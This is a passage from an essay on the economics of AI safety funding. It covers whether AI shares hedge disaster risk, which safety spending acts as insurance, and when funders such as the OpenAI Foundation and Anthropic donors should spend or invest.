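The hedge is only partial because households can't buy most AI equity. The paper compares these results with the technology-heavy NASDAQ, which has gained about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. Faster earnings growth could explain part of the difference, as the paper acknowledges, so high prices for AI shares are weak evidence that people are buying them as insurance.

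Another result is that very risk-averse households may want to stop AI development even if it would probably benefit them, because they can't insure against the bad outcome. Chen's preface says that this proposition is incorrect as written and holds only if extinction risk is left out.

Government transfers could provide the missing insurance. In the model's most extreme case, total consumption grows tenfold, but ordinary households consume half as much as before the singularity. If the government taxed the owners of AI at 30%, ordinary households would instead consume 3.5 times as much as before, even with more than a quarter of the revenue wasted. Society could insure itself by preparing such a tax in advance, which would help even households that own no AI shares, provided the government could still collect it.

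### Which safety work resembles insurance

Relief and recovery are the clearest examples of safety spending as insurance, because backup power, food stocks and plans for restoring damaged computer systems help most when people have lost the most. The return required of this spending depends on the size of the loss. If consumption in the disaster fell only to 0.8 instead of 0.5, the required return would be −3.4% a year rather than −12%. The required return also depends on who gets the relief, since help for a worker who loses half her income in a boom is insurance too.

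Preventing a non-fatal disaster resembles insurance only if ordinary growth would take the disaster's place. In the three-state example, lowering the probability of disaster from 5% to 4% is then worth about 1% of today's consumption, and the implied return is −4% a year. But the AI systems that could cause a disaster may also be the ones that could cause a boom. If a boom takes the disaster's place, the gain is larger, but most of it is consumption that people made rich by the boom value little. The same cut in risk is then worth 1.6% of today's consumption, and the implied return is 10.8% a year.

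Protection against routine harm is much less like insurance. Suppose a security programme prevents fraud equal to 1% of everyone's consumption. It saves people the most in the boom, when consumption is highest, and the least in the disaster. Its discount rate in the example is 15.3%. Research that mainly makes AI products reliable enough to sell is even more like an AI share, because most of its benefits come if AI succeeds commercially.

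Spending to reduce extinction risk is not insurance, because it doesn't move money from futures where people are rich to futures where they are poor. It also differs from a share in an AI company, whatever its implied return when measured in goods.

Many projects belong in several of these groups. A monitoring system for AI agents might catch fraud every day, give an early warning of an attack and slightly lower the risk of extinction. An analyst should value these benefits separately and add up the present values, as Weitzman did for carbon. Averaging the discount rates instead gives a different answer, even over ten years. If half of a project's average payoff is as safe as the bond and the other half is as risky as the AI share, the two rates average 14.2%, but a rate of 11.1% gives the right present value.

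## Whether a safety funder should spend now or invest first

A foundation with a fixed sum for AI safety has to decide when to spend it. If it invests the money in shares first, it can also spend the earnings on safety, so a high return is a reason to wait.

### When waiting pays

Waiting has two costs. The money may come too late, because a catastrophe has already happened or because people have already settled how to build and control advanced AI. Each dollar may also achieve less than it would today, for example because other funders have paid for the best projects. A funder should wait only while

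return > yearly chance that it becomes too late + yearly fall in what a dollar achieves.

The consumption discount rate doesn't appear, because the funder is comparing safety work now with safety work later.

At an illustrative annual return of 30%, $1 grows to $3.71 in five years. If there is a 15% chance each year that it becomes too late for the money to help, there is a 44.4% chance that it can still help after five years. If the good a dollar does halves every three years, a dollar spent in year five does 31.5% as much good as one spent today. Multiplying these three numbers shows that investing $1 for five years is worth the same, in expectation, as spending $0.52 today, so the funder should spend now. At a return of 60%, the same calculation gives $1.47, so the funder should wait.

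The break-even return is about 48%. Investing first is better when (1 + return) × (1 − chance) × (1 − fall) is more than 1. Adding the 15% chance and the 21% yearly fall gives only 36%, because adding percentages is accurate only when they are small. The table shows the break-even return for other assumptions.

| Yearly chance that it becomes too late | A dollar achieves half as much every three years | No change | Twice as much every three years |
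|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 5% | −16% |
| 15% | 48% | 18% | −7% |
| 30% | 80% | 43% | 13% |

A funder who expects safety work to become cheaper, perhaps because AI systems will do much of it, might wait even if the investment loses money. In this table, that expectation affects the decision more than the chance of spending too late.

The rule applies only to the next dollar spent. A foundation that spent everything this year would run out of good projects long before it had spent all its money, so the last dollars would achieve little. Most large funders should therefore spend some now and some later, even when the rule favours spending the first dollar now.

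### Patient philanthropy

The best-known argument for waiting, made by Trammell (2018) in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, does not depend on AI. Most investors are impatient. If they discount their own later well-being by 2% a year and the market return is 7%, the cost of producing a given amount of well-being rises by only about 5% a year. A donor with no pure time preference can invest at 7% and do roughly 2% more good for every year of waiting, which compounds to more than six times as much good over a century.

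*Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), an interview, uses land to show how other people's impatience lowers the price of resources in the distant future. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as buying the land outright, so someone who buys the land and sells such a lease pays only about 10% of the price for the use of the land after year 100.

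If everyone were perfectly patient, the cost of doing good would rise as fast as the market return, and a funder would gain nothing by waiting. Whether a funder should wait also depends on what other funders do. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, finds that when patient and impatient funders support the same cause, in the simplest cases the patient ones spend nothing early and the impatient ones spend nothing later.

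Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that poor people would rather have the money now, since they could invest it themselves. The cost of saving a life may also rise faster than the fund grows. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million lives today. After a century at 7%, the fund would hold $8.68 trillion, but if saving a life then costs $7.5 million, as Bouchard assumes for countries that have become rich, it would save only 1.2 million. Trammell replied that he wants to do what is best for people and their descendants, which means being more patient than they would choose to be. He added that his argument doesn't require waiting exactly a hundred years.

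For AI safety, the benefit of patience is small compared with the other terms. With an η of 1, a 31% return during explosive growth might consist of one percentage point from impatience and thirty from economic growth. If the cost of doing good rises with people's incomes, the patient donor gains only the one point, and a 15% yearly chance of being too late easily outweighs it. Trammell edited the 2018 post to say that the argument doesn't apply to research funding.

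### Spending against an unknown deadline

In 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a model of when to spend money on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. One funder controls all the money and each year can spend it on safety research or influence over AI developers, or invest it. Research and influence add up to "preparedness", and the probability of a good outcome rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra work achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again.

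The model's user chooses a forecast for AGI, the difficulty of making it safe, the return on investments, and how quickly extra spending loses its effect. Research can go out of date, and influence can become more expensive as more people compete for it. A separate discount covers other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses for the other inputs, the funder should spend these shares of its capital each year until 2030:

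| Case | Average yearly spending |
|---|---|
| Safety is hard, AGI expected around 2030 | about 35% |
| Intermediate case | about 12% |
| Safety is hard, AGI expected around 2050 | about 6.5% |

They estimated that funders concerned with AI risk were spending at most 3% a year. Yet the best schedule usually did only 5% to 15% better than simply spending each year's investment gains, so a funder can get the timing somewhat wrong without losing much.

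The model's main weakness is that it assumes a single funder. If several funders watch each other and adjust, the problem becomes a game that is much harder to solve. In the original version, an error also made the value of spending after a warning that AGI is near depend on the unit of money. The main results assume no such spending, but the exact percentages are still based on guesses.

A simpler model from May 2026 gives a similar answer for short timelines. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) asks how fast to give away money he earned at a technology company, assuming the money will be useless after a "singularity". The effects of early donations can compound, while later donations benefit from better information. Since he doesn't know which matters more, he would like to give the same amount every year until the singularity.

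If he knew the singularity was five years away, he would give 20% of his starting wealth a year, and if it was ten years away, 10%. If the two dates were equally likely, he would split the money in half and follow one plan with each half, giving 15% of his starting wealth a year for five years and 5% a year for the next five. If he considered a full range of possible dates with a median of seven years, he would give about 20% in the first year and less each year after that. He recommends redoing the calculation before every donation, because each year without a singularity changes the forecast.

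Dickens leaves out investment returns because he expects about 5% a year after inflation, which would hardly change the result. One reader replied that 50% to 100% a year would be reasonable, given the returns of hedge funds that had bet on AI. The break-even return in the earlier example is 48%, so a donor who expects 5% should spend now and one who expects 50% should wait.

### What AI portfolios have earned

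The reader's figure has some support in recent history. Nvidia's shares tripled in one year of the boom, and a fund of chip makers gained 77% over the same period. But Nvidia's shares had lost more than half their value in 2018 and again in 2022. If a share doubles one year and halves the next, its average yearly return is 25%, but its owner has gained nothing.

Dickens answers that nobody can infer a future return of 50% from a few good years, because share prices should already reflect that performance. Shares that do especially well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards, and successful funds tend to fall back to average. To expect above-average returns, a donor needs a reason to think the shares are still underpriced.

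According to the reader, AI, chips, robots and their suppliers make up about 3% of the world's capital and could make up almost all of it after an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves itself). That would mean a thirtyfold gain in about a decade, or roughly 40% a year, which is still below break-even. Even this is probably too optimistic for existing owners, because much of the growth would come from new investment. If a company issues new shares to build ten times as many data centres, a share bought today doesn't become ten times as valuable.

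A plan based on high returns can fail quickly. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). A donor who had counted on 30% a year for five years, and lost a quarter in the first two months, would need 39% a year over the remaining time to reach the same sum. Donors had a worse setback in November 2022, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind one of the largest funders of effective altruism, went bankrupt. Funding for effective altruism, a movement that supports much AI safety work, had grown by roughly 37% a year from 2015 to 2021.

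### Saving for the intelligence explosion

The philosopher Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson nevertheless think large donors should save most of their money. In Forethought's July 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they suggest investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times because markets are not pricing in transformative AI. At the break-even rate of 48%, a tenfold gain justifies waiting only if it comes within six years.

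Their case rests partly on returns, but they also expect the best opportunities to come during the intelligence explosion itself, and they reject the idea that AGI is a deadline after which money is useless. A charity today has to find and train people before it can grow. Once AI systems can replace researchers, a funder could buy a great deal of work on biosecurity or on understanding AI models almost immediately. In terms of the rule, they think the chance of being too late is lower and that a dollar spent later will achieve more.

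According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give about 5% of its money before the end of 2029. Manifund, a platform that funds safety projects, would instead give 30% to 50%.

Manifund's main argument is that other donors' money will grow too. Suppose a donor's $1 billion is half of all philanthropic funding this year, and the donor waits until it has grown to $10 billion. By then, people who now hold shares in AI companies have also become ten times richer and started to give. Total funding has reached $1 trillion a year, so the donor's share has fallen from 50% to 1%.

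This example assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to its share of total funding, so a dollar achieves half as much whenever total funding doubles. That assumption is quite pessimistic, but the conclusion also holds under a milder one. If what a dollar achieves falls only with the square root of total funding, a 500-fold increase in funding makes each dollar about 22 times less effective. Ten times as much money spent after the increase would then achieve less than half as much as the original sum would have before it.

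Manifund also points out that organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and that funders learn from seeing which grants succeed. MacAskill accepts that his argument could fail if giving well on a large scale requires years of real-world learning that no amount of AI labour can speed up. He thinks some of the best grants today may be those that make it possible to spend more later. Manifund replies that most ordinary grants already do that.

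How much such delays matter depends on how predictable AGI is. Suppose a research team needs three years to produce results. If each year brings a 15% chance that it becomes too late, money spent today has a 61% chance of producing results in time, and money spent in five years has a 27% chance. Waiting five years still leaves 44% of the original chance, as it would without the three-year delay, so the case for waiting hasn't changed. But if everyone knows that the decisive moment will come in six years, a team funded today finishes three years early, while one funded in year five finishes two years late.

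Another objection, from Manifund, is that a donor who waits until AI can run a foundation, and then gives it hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI safe, is simply letting AI take over. That seems too strong if people can still check the work, but MacAskill's plan does require the AI systems to be trustworthy before the money meant to make them so has been spent.

### Mission hedging

A funder may also hold AI shares because they should rise if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work is most urgent. If progress stalls, the shares will fall, but there will be more time for safety work. Donors call this mission hedging. In the following illustration, fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a dollar achieves three times as much if progress is fast.

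| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average | Value for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a dollar achieves | 3 | 1 | | |
| Broad share fund, per dollar invested | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 | 3 |
| AI shares, per dollar invested | $2.50 | $0.50 | $1.50 | 4 |

Both investments pay the same on average, but a safety funder achieves a third more with the AI shares. The funder can also earn the risk premium that ordinary investors demand for holding such shares, while suffering less from the risk than they do.

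The hedge only works if the money is still useful when progress is fast. If fast progress brings a two-thirds chance that it is already too late for spending to help, a dollar achieves no more on average than under slow progress, and the hedge has no advantage over the broad fund. If the chance is higher than that, the funder should prefer the broad fund. People who think fast AI will probably kill everyone, or leave no time to act, have little reason to hedge this way.

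Investing first also depends on share prices following AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi found that Nvidia's shares did not move in a clearly unusual way around major model releases, and chip shares fell in the autumn of 2026 while developers kept releasing more capable models. If a funder's investments crash while AI progress continues, safety groups have less money and no extra time to do their work.

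A donor whose wealth depends on AI companies also has a conflict of interest, because they lose money if governments slow those companies down, even when that is the best way to reduce the danger. Putting the shares in a charitable fund removes the personal gain, but the donor may still like the idea of having ten times as much to give away. Nobody has measured how large this bias is. It seems less serious for a donor with a broad fund that includes Nvidia than for one whose whole fortune is in a single developer.

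### The OpenAI Foundation

The largest funder in this position is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of its assets.

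Giving has since increased. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), board chair Taylor promised at least $1 billion over the following year, as an early part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience". By December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on its tax filing.

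A billion dollars is 0.6% of the foundation's assets. At 5%, the lowest rate Cook and Corlouer recommend, it would spend over $8 billion a year. The comparison is rough because their model is about money set aside for AI risk, and the foundation has other aims. Taylor lists four areas: life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. AI model safety is one of three initial topics within AI resilience, alongside biosecurity and the effects of AI on children. It includes independent testing, industry standards and basic research. Taylor doesn't give a separate figure for model safety.

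Very high returns would not be enough to show that a funder this large should wait. If OpenAI's value rose a hundredfold in six years, the foundation would have $16.7 trillion. Assuming a 15% chance each year that it becomes too late to help, and effectiveness that halves every three years, the rule implies that each dollar kept is worth $9.40 spent now, which favours waiting. But those assumptions suit a small donor, whose spending doesn't affect what the next dollar achieves. A foundation that struggles to find good uses for a few billion dollars now would find it far harder to spend trillions, unless it had used the intervening years to build organisations that could use the money.

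The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case of a safety funder that depends on an AI company. Its money for independent tests of AI models comes from shares in OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads its resilience programme. The foundation can give grantees long contracts and leave them free to publish, but a finding that slowed OpenAI down could still lower the value of the shares that fund the tests.

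### Donors with Anthropic shares

Many employees and early investors of Anthropic have promised to give money away but cannot easily sell their shares yet, so a donor who already has cash has a reason to give before their money arrives. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) considers a gift of $100,000 that would increase an organisation's funding by 9% this year but by only 1% next year, once the new donors arrive. If the good a dollar does falls in proportion to total funding, the $100,000 would have to grow to $900,000 within a year to justify waiting.

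The same post lists the risks that Anthropic could fail, that its employees might have to wait a long time before they can sell their shares, and that they might prefer other causes. Organisations that had expanded in expectation of the employees' money would then need donors who had kept some in reserve. A few large donors could keep such a reserve, preferably outside AI shares, though a small donor can't do much to help.

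The shareholders themselves have to wait until they can sell, regardless of the rule, and they hold far more in one company than mission hedging would require. Once they can sell, many will want to give at the same time, so each of their dollars will probably achieve less than a dollar does now. They can reduce this problem by choosing projects and promising multi-year grants before they sell, which gives research groups time to hire.
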